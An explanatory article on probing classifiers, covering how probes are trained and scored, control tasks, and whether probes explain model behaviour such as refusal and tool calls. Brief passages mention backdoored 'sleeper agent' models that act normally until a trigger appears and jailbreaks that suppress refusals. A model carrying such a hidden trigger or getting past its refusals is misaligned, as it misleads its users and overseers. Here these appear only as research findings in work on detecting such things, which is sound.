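# What Probing Classifiers Can Explain About a Model's Behaviour

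## What is a probing classifier, and what does its accuracy show?

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict a label from the internal activations of a larger neural network, whose weights stay frozen while the probe learns. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network carries partway through its computation, for instance whether a language model's activations differ systematically between nouns and verbs. If the probe predicts the label well on examples it was not trained on, the label is decodable from the activations. Researchers have argued for years about what else a good score shows.

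*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) traces the method to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed lists of numbers that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied the same idea to image recognition. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier at many layers of a network, called these classifiers "probes", and compared them to thermometers that take the temperature in many places at once. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error in naming the object in a picture fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they list.

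Many language researchers adopted the method. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date its peak to 2016–2019, when many studies tested whether syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length could be extracted from a layer. In his critical review of this work, Belinkov found that researchers took a good score as a sign of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining these words, and sometimes as a sign of how the model performs its task. He concluded that probes can support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another, but that finding out what the model uses requires an intervention, a deliberate change to its activations.

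Much current work uses probes more for detection than for studying what grammatical information models encode. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini, its main language model, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive for this because Gemini computes the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses probes to separate true from false in medical question answering, and *Excess Separability* (2026) uses them to look for signs that a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data. Researchers also continue to use probes to study linguistic information, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African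 Languages* (2025).

### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. This list is a vector, written h. The model in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of what written reasoning contributes to a model's answers, has 42 layers and 3,584 activations per token at each layer. A probe usually takes one vector as input, so the researcher has to choose a layer and either pick one token, often the last, or average the vectors of several tokens.

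The researcher also needs a dataset of texts with labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English sentences in which every word carries one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Their linear probe computes

softmax(Ah + b)

where A is a table of weights with 45 rows, one per tag, and b is a list of 45 offsets. Each row of A multiplies the activations one by one and adds up the results; with the offset added, that gives one raw score per tag. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1, like probabilities.

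In the sentence "They book flights early", the word "book" is a verb, though it could be a noun elsewhere. The researcher runs the whole sentence through the frozen model and saves the vector h for "book" at, say, layer 20. With only three tags for simplicity, Ah + b might be 3 for verb, 1 for noun and 0 for adjective. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The probe predicts "verb", which matches the annotators' tag.

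Training adjusts A and b, over many such words, so that the correct tag gets a higher probability. It does not change the language model. Training a linear probe is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

A probe with one hidden layer puts an extra step in between:

softmax(W₂ g(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

Here W₁ and b₁ turn the activations into a new list of numbers, g replaces every negative number in that list with zero, and W₂ and b₂ turn the result into scores for the labels. The zeroing step lets the probe learn patterns that no weighted sum captures, such as a label that applies when exactly one of two activations is high. Without that step, the two tables of weights would be equivalent to a single table, and the probe would be linear again. Researchers choose the size of the hidden layer. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African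 Languages* uses 50 units, and Hewitt and Liang's experiments use 1,000 by default. The medical study trains both kinds of probe at the same layer, on the reasoning that a clearly better score from the hidden-layer version would mean that a single direction in the activations does not capture the whole signal.

With 45 tags and 3,584 activations, even a linear probe has 161,325 adjustable numbers. That is enough to fit many accidental patterns in its training data, so its score has to come from held-out examples. Researchers usually split the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final score. Related examples should stay in the same set, because otherwise a probe could score well by recognising a question it was trained on. Kramár and colleagues allowed no prompt to appear in more than one set, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* groups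 its data by underlying question, so that variants of one question stay together.

### Property labels and behaviour labels

The tag "verb" for "book" is a property label. It describes the input and is true regardless of which model, if any, processes the sentence.

A behaviour label records what the probed model did. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its running example, labelling each prompt 1 if the model refused it and 0 if the model complied. The same prompts can therefore have different labels for different models.

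Property labels and behaviour labels are easy to confuse in safety work, because the properties of interest often occur together with the behaviours of interest. The Gemini probe predicts whether a prompt is an attempt at cyber-misuse, which is a property label. Whether Gemini refused the prompt would be a behaviour label. The two labels differ when a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get past a model's refusals) succeeds, because the prompt is still harmful but the model complied.

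### Accuracy, AUROC and cross-entropy

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples for which the probe's prediction matches the label. It is easy to misread. For example, if a model refuses 5 prompts in 100, a "probe" that ignores the activations and always answers "complied" has an accuracy of 95%. Belinkov uses an invented score of 87.8 to make the general point that we can't tell whether a score is high or low without something to compare it with.

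When there are only two labels, the probe can give each example a single score, and the researcher picks a threshold above which the prediction counts as positive. AUROC doesn't depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Suppose two refused prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three answered prompts score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The refused prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one refused and one answered prompt, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A probe that always answers "complied" gets only 0.5, because all its scores tie. But a probe with a perfect AUROC can still make many errors in use if the threshold is set badly, so it helps to see both accuracy and AUROC. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports both. On one of its tasks, the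 linear probe and the hidden-layer probe each reach an accuracy of about 80%, and the linear probe has an AUROC of 0.846.

Cross-entropy also measures how confident the probe was. It is the average, over all examples, of minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, and it is measured in bits. In the worked sentence, the correct tag had a probability of 0.844, which gives about 0.25 bits. An even guess gives 1 bit with two labels and about 5.5 bits with all 45 tags. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, giving 6.6 bits when the correct label had a probability of 0.01. Accuracy counts a correct prediction the same whether its probability was 0.51 or 0.99, but cross-entropy is lower for the second. Most probes are trained to minimise cross-entropy, though software usually reports it with natural logarithms, and dividing that figure by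 0.693 converts it to bits.

### Four claims that a score can seem to support

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) has a handy example: a probe for whether a restaurant reviewer liked the service, in reviews that also contain opinions about the food. Imagine further that a language model reads each review and decides whether to recommend the restaurant, and that the probe does well on held-out reviews. Someone might then claim any of the following:

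- The label is decodable: a probe of this kind can predict from these activations whether the reviewer liked the service.
- The probe measures the property in its name: its score follows opinions of the service, and not something that tends to go with them, such as opinions of the food.
- The model uses the property: what its activations carry about the service makes a difference to whether it recommends the restaurant.
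- The property explains the behaviour: it accounts for why the model recommends the restaurants that it does.

People easily move from one of these claims to the next, partly because a phrase like "the model represents service quality" can mean any of them. But probe accuracy is direct evidence only of decodability, because of how it is computed.

A probe's accuracy is the fraction of its predictions that match the labels, which enter the calculation only as zeros and ones, whatever they stand for. Suppose every reviewer in a dataset either liked both the service and the food or disliked both. A "service probe" and a "food probe" would then train on identical data and get identical scores, so nobody could tell from the accuracy which of the two they had built. Real datasets rarely have a perfect correlation like this, but a strong one is enough to make accuracy a poor guide to what the probe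 measures.

A probe's accuracy does not depend on anything the model computes after the probed layer. Once a researcher has the labels and the saved activations from layer 20, deleting every later layer would leave the probe's accuracy unchanged, even though the model could no longer recommend anything. Accuracy therefore cannot show whether the model's output depends on the decoded information. Barez and colleagues note that a layer can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports experimental evidence that many of the features a probe weights can be decoded but are not used by later layers. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses about causes, then testing those hypotheses by intervening on the model.

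Explaining the behaviour requires still more evidence, because a model might give some weight to the service and still base most of its recommendations on price. Joshi and colleagues make the same distinctions for refusal. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, they accept that refusal is decodable from that layer but reject the claim that the layer computes refusal, since some other concept in an earlier layer could be causing both the activations and the refusal. They say that even a successful intervention shows only that changing the activations there changes refusal under the conditions tested, not that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism.

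Whether information is decodable depends on the kind of probe, the layer and the dataset. A low score shows only that this probe failed on that layer and dataset, and the information may still be there. A high score may partly reflect memorisation by the probe, which Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are meant to detect using random labels.

For some purposes, though, decodability is enough. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 case involving "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear detector picked out the triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, and such an alarm is useful whether or not it explains anything. But it has to keep working on new kinds of input, and a good test score doesn't guarantee that either. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

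## Can a probe trained to predict a behaviour explain that behaviour?

A linear probe at the last layer of a language model can predict some of the model's behaviour perfectly without being trained, yet it explains almost nothing about that behaviour.

### A perfect probe at the last layer

Suppose a model has to answer a question with "yes" or "no". The model rescales the activations that come out of its last layer, a step called normalisation, and the result is a vector h. The model also stores an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. It scores a token just as a linear probe scores a label, by multiplying h by the token's output vector and adding up the products. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. If u_yes and u_no are the output vectors for the two answers, then

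score of "yes" − score of "no" = u_yes · h − u_no · h = (u_yes − u_no) · h

The right-hand side is a linear probe whose weights are the difference between the two output vectors and whose offset is zero. Under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs the token with the highest score, it picks "yes" over "no" exactly when the probe's output is positive. The probe therefore predicts the model's answers with 100% accuracy and an AUROC of 1 on any set of questions where the model answers "yes" to some and "no" to others.

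For example, suppose there are three activations instead of thousands, with h = (2, −1, 0.5), u_yes = (1, 0, 2) and u_no = (0.5, 1, 1). The scores are 3 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no". The probe's weights are (0.5, −1, 1), and their dot product with h is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, the difference between the scores. If the model sampled its answer from the two words' probabilities, it would say "yes" about 92% of the time. The probe would give the same probability, but it could no longer predict every answer correctly.

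This probe shows only that the model said "yes" because "yes" had the higher score, which is true of every "yes" the model gives. Such a probe would predict the answers perfectly for a model that recalled the relevant fact, a model that agrees with whatever the user suggests, or an untrained network with random weights.

The derivation has limited scope, though. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes a method that defines a concept's direction starting from the same subtraction of output vectors, and points out that concepts like truthfulness do not map to particular pairs of tokens. Refusal doesn't either, since a model can refuse in many different words. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the mathematical guarantees for such directions hold only at the last layer. Nothing guarantees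 that a linear probe at a middle layer can predict a refusal, so we learn something about the model when one does.

### Predicting a behaviour before the model produces it

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, tested how early such predictions can succeed. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, two-option multiple-choice questions and prompted it to write an explanation before choosing. They then trained linear probes to predict the eventual choice from the activations at layer 18 of 32 at the last token of the prompt, when the model had not yet written any of its explanation. One question was whether cells called osteoclasts deposit or resorb bone. The model wrote two sentences about osteoclasts before it answered "B", and the probe had to predict "B" before the model wrote either sentence.

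The probes beat chance on all eight multiple-choice datasets. Accuracy reached 88% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, but was poor on some of the others. Ashok and May then let the probes abstain. They used a validation set to find the lowest confidence at which at least 90% of a probe's predictions matched the model's choice. Whenever a probe was less confident than that, the model wrote its explanation as usual. Across 27 text-classification datasets, this reduced the computation needed to run the model by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4%.

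The same method had mixed success on other behaviours. When the model was told to refuse malicious requests, the probe made a confident prediction about whether it would refuse in 83% of cases. For whether the model would decline to answer unanswerable questions, the probe made a confident prediction in 44% of cases on one dataset and 15% on another. Over 90% of these confident predictions were right. Predicting whether the model would break a required JSON format was harder, and on one of three datasets the probe abstained every time. Probes for whether the model would be confident in its answer typically made a prediction in only about 4% of cases.

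The probes' accuracy was close to random when predicting whether the model would answer a question incorrectly. Ashok and May suggest that linear probes can only use knowledge that the activations already encode well, so they struggle with anything the model could not work out. Another possible reason is that an answer is wrong when the model's choice differs from the correct option, and a linear probe can't learn to detect that difference even if it could decode the choice and the correct option separately. Linear probes don't always fail at predicting correctness, though. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports that they predict the correctness of a final answer well above chance from early in a model's written reasoning. Those probes could use activations from reasoning that the model had already begun to write.

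Unlike the last-layer probe, these probes could have failed. When Ashok and May used activations from the first quarter of a question's tokens, accuracy on one dataset was close to random. The successes show that some information about the answer is available before the explanation begins. That counts against the view that the model only works out its answer while writing the explanation, at least for questions where the probe is reliably right.

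But early prediction leaves at least two rival explanations open. The first is a common cause, like the one Joshi and colleagues raise for refusal. The prompt could affect the probed activations and the answer by separate routes. The probed vector comes from one token at one layer, and the model can also use the activations of every earlier token when it writes its answer.

The other possibility is that the input makes the behaviour easy to predict. If a model mostly follows instructions but refuses malicious requests, a probe that detects only malicious wording would predict refusal very well, because the prompts the model refuses would be almost the same as the malicious ones. Ashok and May do not compare their probes with a classifier given only the text, so their results can't exclude this.

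One of their side results suggests that something similar happened with the multiple-choice questions. The probes tended to mispredict the model's choice on questions that the model got wrong. Because each question had two options, these mispredictions matched the correct answer, as you'd expect if the probes were partly detecting which option looked right. This also explains why replacing the model's answers with the probes' predictions slightly improved accuracy on average, a result that surprised Ashok and May.

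### Prediction and explanation as different jobs

Statisticians have long faced a version of this problem. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) distinguishes explanatory modelling, which uses statistical models to test causal theories, from predictive modelling, which uses them to predict new observations. She argues that researchers often conflate the two and assume that success at one brings success at the other.

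She lists four differences. An explanatory model is meant to represent causes, while a predictive model only has to capture associations. Researchers build an explanatory model from a theory, but often build a predictive one from the data. They use explanatory models to test hypotheses that they already hold, and predictive models to say something about cases they have not seen. The last difference is in which errors they can tolerate. For a numerical prediction, Shmueli gives the standard breakdown:

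expected squared error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Bias comes from using the wrong model, and estimation variance comes from fitting it on a limited sample. An explanatory modeller tries to minimise bias in order to get the theory right, while a predictive modeller tries to minimise the sum of squared bias and estimation variance. Suppose including a weak but real cause would lower squared bias by 0.01 and raise estimation variance by 0.05. Leaving it out would then give better predictions, even though the model would describe the real causes less accurately.

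A probe is a predictive model on all four counts. Its training rewards any association that improves prediction, so a large weight in a probe is not evidence of a cause. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) criticises a related practice in research on word embeddings, where researchers predict human-readable attributes from the embeddings and conclude that the model has learned those attributes. It calls this the "prediction-as-explanation" assumption. *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) shows that this assumption can fail badly, because even random features were predictable to some degree.

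Shmueli still thinks prediction can be useful for theory. Predictive models can turn up patterns that suggest new causal hypotheses, and they show roughly how predictable a phenomenon is. Ashok and May's probes do both. If a probe can predict 88% of a model's answers on ARC before the model starts its explanation, then a causal theory of those answers that predicts far fewer of them is probably missing something.

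### The circularity objection

Suppose a researcher offers the causal explanation "the model refused because its refusal direction was active". A direction here is a list of weights, one for each activation, like those of a linear probe. It is active when the activations score highly on it. The phrase draws heavily on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which showed that adding such a direction to models' activations made them refuse harmless requests.

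If someone finds the refusal direction with a probe, the direction is the set of weights that best separates refused prompts from answered ones. "The refusal direction was active" then means that the activations resembled those that usually come before a refusal. Used as an explanation, this amounts to saying that the model refused because it was in the sort of state in which it refuses. In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, a would-be doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power of causing sleep. Explaining a refusal by the refusal direction could be just as circular, even though the direction is specified by a few thousand numbers.

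The objection is correct at the last layer, as the "yes" and "no" derivation shows. At an earlier layer, the explanation is only slightly more than a tautology. It could be false, because the model might refuse when the direction is inactive.

Scientists often identify a state by its effect and then use that state to explain the effect. Opium, for example, contains something that causes sleep. Chemists isolated morphine from it in the early nineteenth century, and could then identify the substance without observing its effect on anyone. People get sleepy after taking it, changing the dose changes the effect, and knowing how it acts in the body led researchers to predict which other drugs would block it. So "there is something in opium that causes sleep" was a poor explanation but not an empty one, and it improved as people learned more about the substance.

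By the same reasoning, a state inside a model can explain a behaviour even if researchers first found it through that behaviour, provided they can also identify it in some other way. The state must occur before the behaviour, changing it must change the behaviour, and it should predict something the researchers did not use to find it.

Ramsification, a term from philosophy, means defining things by what they do. It takes a theory that contains new terms and lets those terms refer to whatever makes the theory's statements true, or as nearly true as possible. Hänni, writing on LessWrong for a team of alignment researchers, proposes using this to find concepts in activations. You write down how a concept should behave, then search the model for a feature that behaves that way. His main example is a 2022 method for finding a model's representation of truth without labels. The method looks for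 a score that flips when a statement is negated and that marks either the statement or its negation as clearly true. It found a feature that correlated fairly well with actual truth.

A probe for refusal defines its state by a single relation, that refusals tend to follow it. Many different things could satisfy that definition. Adding relations rules some of them out, but sometimes not enough. Hänni points out that if you search for a model's preferences by looking for something that obeys the axioms of rational choice, the expected value of *any* quantity will pass. You might find the model's estimate of how much money is at stake and mistake it for its preferences.

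### Trying the objection and the reply on tool calls

*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) provides a good test case. It studies when reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they act, decide whether to call a tool (an outside program they can use). In tests of two models on two benchmarks, linear probes predicted the decision before the first token of reasoning, with over 95% accuracy in three of the four model-benchmark combinations and over 90% in the fourth. One possible explanation of a tool call is therefore that the model made it because its tool-call direction was active before it started to reason.

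The timing fits a causal explanation, since the model had not yet begun its reasoning or called anything. Manipulating the activations also supports one. The researchers built steering vectors (directions to add to the activations) from the activations before generation, and adding these changed the models' decisions. As a check, they also added a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, which changed no decisions.

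That check matters because pushing a model's activations hard in almost any direction can disturb the model. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a similar study of answers to questions, steering along the probe's direction always flipped more answers than steering at right angles to it, but steering at right angles also had a "non-negligible" effect. If the researchers had reported only the flips from the probe's direction, readers would have overestimated how much the effect depended on that direction.

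The evidence that this explanation predicts something new is weaker. Steering towards or away from a tool call also changed the written reasoning, although the labels recorded only whether the model called the tool. This is some evidence, but a model that is about to act differently would probably write different reasoning anyway. The probes' accuracy also dropped significantly once the models started thinking. If the direction marked a settled decision that the model carried forward, we would expect it to stay easy to decode. Perhaps the model stores the decision differently once it starts writing, or partly reconsiders it while reasoning.

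The explanation isn't independent of the behaviour, because the researchers used the models' decisions about tool calls to find the direction. A better candidate would come from a probe trained on a property label, such as whether the question needs information that the model lacks. If that probe found a state which also controlled tool calls, "it called the tool because it registered that it lacked the information" would be a real explanation. It could also be wrong, for example if the model registered the gap and made up an answer anyway.

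*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises a 2025 experiment by Zhao and colleagues that separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Since a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it, saying "it refused because it represented the request as harmful" does more than restate that it refused.

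So the circularity objection is too strong if it means that the tool-call direction explains nothing. The direction identifies a specific change that, made at a point before any reasoning, alters the decision. But it doesn't explain what the state represents or why this prompt produced it, which is most of what someone asking "why did it call the tool?" wants to know.

Identifying states by their effects can also group different states together. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. Refusals based on safety or content policy were more similar to each other than to refusals based on the model's lack of an ability. But steering with each direction produced a similar trade-off between refusing when the model should and refusing too much. Someone with only the steering results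 might well have concluded that there was a single refusal state. Manipulating a state is therefore poor evidence about which state it is, even though it is good evidence that the state matters.

### What a mechanistic explanation would have to include

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain neural networks through their internal workings. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic. It must concern the network itself, not the wider software around it. It must refer to things that really exist in the network, and it must make predictions that could turn out false. Finally, it must be causal-mechanistic, meaning it gives the full chain of causes, step by step, with no unexplained gaps.

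Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this last condition with an older account, on which X explains Y whenever knowing X changes the probability of Y. By that standard, every probe that beats chance would be an explanation, including the one for "yes" and "no". The older account has well-known problems. As they point out, it would let us explain ice cream sales by the number of shark attacks.

They also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a model. Behavioural faithfulness only requires the explanation to give the same outputs as the model. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to match, so the activations at each layer must be close to what the explanation predicts. The last-layer probe illustrates the difference, because its behavioural faithfulness is perfect for the choice between "yes" and "no" but it has no intermediate steps to check.

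The tool-call direction comes closer to an explanation, since it picks out a real state inside the model and yields testable predictions. But nobody has traced how the prompt produces that state, or how the state leads to the tool call many tokens later.

Requiring the explanation to be about the network itself creates an extra difficulty for behaviour labels. A network computes probabilities for one next token at a time. Refusing, or calling a tool after a page of reasoning, happens over many tokens, with a sampling program choosing each token and feeding it back in. A probe that predicts the eventual behaviour from the prompt leaves out this process. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explanations of the network alone may not be enough to account for what the whole system does.

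Meeting the four conditions doesn't make an explanation good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), draws on several philosophers of science for a list of "explanatory virtues", features that make an explanation more likely to be true. The paper gives special weight to three:

- *Fruitfulness* is success on data that the explanation's inventors did not have. The paper contrasts it with accuracy, which is fit to the data they did have.
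- *Simplicity* can mean few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates the explanation.
- *Hard-to-varyness* means that you can't tweak the explanation to cope with awkward results without making it worse.

Probes can be fruitful. When Ashok and May trained probes on some datasets and tested them on others, replacing the model's answers with the probes' confident predictions lowered accuracy by only 2.3% on average.

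Hard-to-varyness is more of a problem. The paper measures it by taking the logarithm of the probability that the explanation assigns to the data and subtracting a measure of the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this score. Suppose a model refuses a prompt although its refusal direction is inactive. A defender of the explanation could say that a different refusal direction must have been active, and with at least 11 to choose from, that would often fit. Each extra direction makes the explanation more complex, so adding one is justified only if it predicts refusals that the others miss. If researchers add directions only after seeing the refusals, the "refusal direction" explanation can fit any result.

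The paper rates a simple method related to probing, which explains a model by sorting its activations into clusters, as falsifiable but not causal-mechanistic. It does not rate probes, but the same seems right for a probe used without interventions. The paper also finds shortcomings in more ambitious methods. For example, it rates circuit analysis, which traces the parts of a network involved in a task, well on causes but badly on unification, because researchers usually explain each task separately.

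What counts as good enough also depends on the purpose, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge. Ashok and May wanted to save computation, and whether a probe's prediction is circular doesn't matter for that purpose.

### Grounding the explanation in behaviour across contexts

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, the philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that looking inside a model can settle what its states are. They are interested in whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They describe the usual approach as finding an internal state and checking it against a list of features. For a belief, the list might require the state to be mostly accurate, cohere with related states, occur across many topics and guide what the model does.

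Friedman and Duede object that quite different states could satisfy the same list of criteria. Philosophers distinguish believing something from merely accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. For the length of a trial, a lawyer might accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Like belief, acceptance guides action, occurs across subjects and has to be fairly coherent. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same when the setting changes, whereas acceptance varies with the practical stakes. A probe trained on true and false sentences in one setting can't distinguish the two, because both would predict the same labels. Designing a dataset on which a probe could distinguish them would, they say, be a research task in itself.

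Their alternative is to start with what models do across many contexts, varying, for example, the wording of prompts, the tools available and the length of the conversation. They want researchers to use what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. They borrow the idea of putting behaviour first from a 2017 argument in neuroscience that someone who studied only an ostrich feather would probably never arrive at the idea of flight. You have to know that birds fly before you can ask how feathers contribute to flight.

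The argument about rival states seems right, and it applies equally to "refusal" and "tool-call" directions. But behavioural tests have the opposite weakness. One of Friedman and Duede's examples is a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues, which found that models' stated beliefs and choices of tools shifted after long conversations or reading. The result matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a model late in a conversation, but it doesn't identify what changed inside the model, and, as Friedman and Duede say, we can state it without referring to real beliefs. They don't reject work on internals, and mainly want behaviour to guide it.

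The two approaches work well together for tool calls. Suppose one researcher thinks the tool-call direction tracks whether the model lacks some information, and another thinks it only tracks whether the prompt looks like a search query. On an ordinary benchmark, the questions that need a search probably tend to look like search queries, so both accounts predict nearly the same decisions. Steering won't distinguish them either. A severe test would use prompts where the two properties differ. The researchers could put the answer in the prompt while keeping the question worded like a search query, or write a casual remark that requires current facts to answer. If the direction stayed active when the answer was already in the prompt, that would count against the missing-information account, however accurate the probe had been on the benchmark.

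## Did the probe find the property in the activations, or learn the task itself?

We need some reason to think that the probe found a direction in the activations before we ask what that direction tracks. A probe trains on thousands of labelled examples, and it might learn the task from those, using the activations only to identify the word. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about Hewitt and Liang's paper, compares this to a camera. Researchers can train a network to classify a camera's photos, but that doesn't mean the camera has learned image classification. Likewise, if activations preserve everything about a sentence, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task that it could have learned from the sentence itself.

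Suppose a model's activations encode the identity of each word, as activations usually do, but don't separate adjectives from adverbs. During training, the probe could memorise that "quick" is an adjective and "quickly" is an adverb. It would then tag both words correctly in new sentences, and we'd wrongly conclude that the model distinguishes adjectives from adverbs.

### How a control task works

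Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise in this way. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Book" might get the tag for prepositions. It would then count as a preposition in "They book flights early" and in "She closed the book", in the training data and the test data alike. They trained the same kind of probe on the same activations with these new labels, and calculated

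selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The language model can't have learned the random labels, because they have nothing to do with language. The probe can't find a rule for them either, since knowing the label for "book" doesn't help predict the label for "magazine". To get "book" right in a new sentence, the probe has to identify the word from the activations and then output the label it memorised for that word.

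The score on the control task has a ceiling because the probe has no label to recall for words that never occur in the training data, so it can get them right only by chance. Suppose 96% of the words in the test text also occur in the training text, and chance accuracy is 10%. The highest expected score is then 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.10, or 96.4%.

The control score depends on the activations as well as the probe, because the probe can recall a word's label only if the activations make the word easy to identify. The same probe can therefore have different selectivity at different layers.

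### The results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang ran their main experiments on the first of two layers in ELMo, a 2018 language model that represents each word in context. ELMo is tiny by current standards, so the exact percentages are mostly of historical interest. The table gives their results for two tasks, each with two kinds of probe.

| Task and probe | Setting | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
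|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | dropout of 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| | rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | default (1,000 units) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| | dropout of 0.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
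| | weight decay of 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Dependency edges, one hidden layer | default (1,000 units) | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| | dropout of 0.4 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| | weight decay of 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

On the real part-of-speech task, the default linear probe scores 97.2% and the default hidden-layer probe scores 97.3%. On random labels, the hidden-layer probe scores more than 20 points higher. Its extra 0.1 points on the real task could easily come from its greater ability to memorise, so they are poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech non-linearly.

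The linear probe also learned random labels well enough to get 71.2% of them right, even though researchers often choose this kind of probe because they think it is too simple to learn a task by itself.

A high score on the control task shows that a probe could have memorised its way through the real task, but not that it did. The probe for the real task is trained separately, on different labels, and may have found something much easier than memorising a vocabulary. The probes' errors are slightly more direct evidence. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear and ten hidden-layer probes and compared their mistakes. The hidden-layer probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", but they often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the annotators had tagged it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect, but did not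 test, that these probes detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and then combined them into a tag. If so, the probes, rather than ELMo, made the combination.

### Making a probe less able to memorise

Dropout was the most popular way to regularise a probe. During training, it sets a random share of the probe's inputs, and of any hidden units, to zero. On the part-of-speech task, it slightly lowered the hidden-layer probe's selectivity, from 4.5 to 4.1, and lowered that of a probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4. Dropout is meant to reduce the gap between training and test scores, but a probe that memorises words has little such gap, because most of the same words appear in the test set.

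Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better, raising selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 while lowering accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Ten numbers are apparently enough to sort words into 45 tags, but they make it harder to store an arbitrary label for every word. Hewitt and Liang made a similar change to the linear probe by limiting its weight matrix to rank 10, which forces it to reduce the activations to ten numbers before scoring the tags. They concluded that probes with hundreds of hidden units, which were common at the time, were needlessly large.

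Weight decay, which penalises large weights, was most useful on dependency edges, where the probe has to find each word's grammatical parent in the sentence, such as "book" for "flights" in "They book flights early". The control task can't give each word a fixed parent because sentences differ in length, so it randomly assigns each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. The hidden-layer probe did slightly better on these arbitrary rules than on real grammar, for a selectivity of −0.7. A weight decay of 0.1 raised that to 6.2 but lowered accuracy on the real task by 1.8 points. Hewitt and Liang also found no setting that worked in every case, so anyone who wants a selective hidden-layer probe has to search for a suitable one.

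The bilinear probe scores every pair of words by multiplying their activation vectors with a matrix of weights. Hewitt and Liang give its default selectivity as 16.7 in their text, but in their results table that number is in the row with dropout. The default is 6.6, and a separate run in the same paper gave 6.7. So the default bilinear probe is more selective than the hidden-layer one by about 7 points, not 17. Dropout therefore worked very well for this probe, better than the weight decay they picked for it. Their warning about dropout applies to probes with hidden layers.

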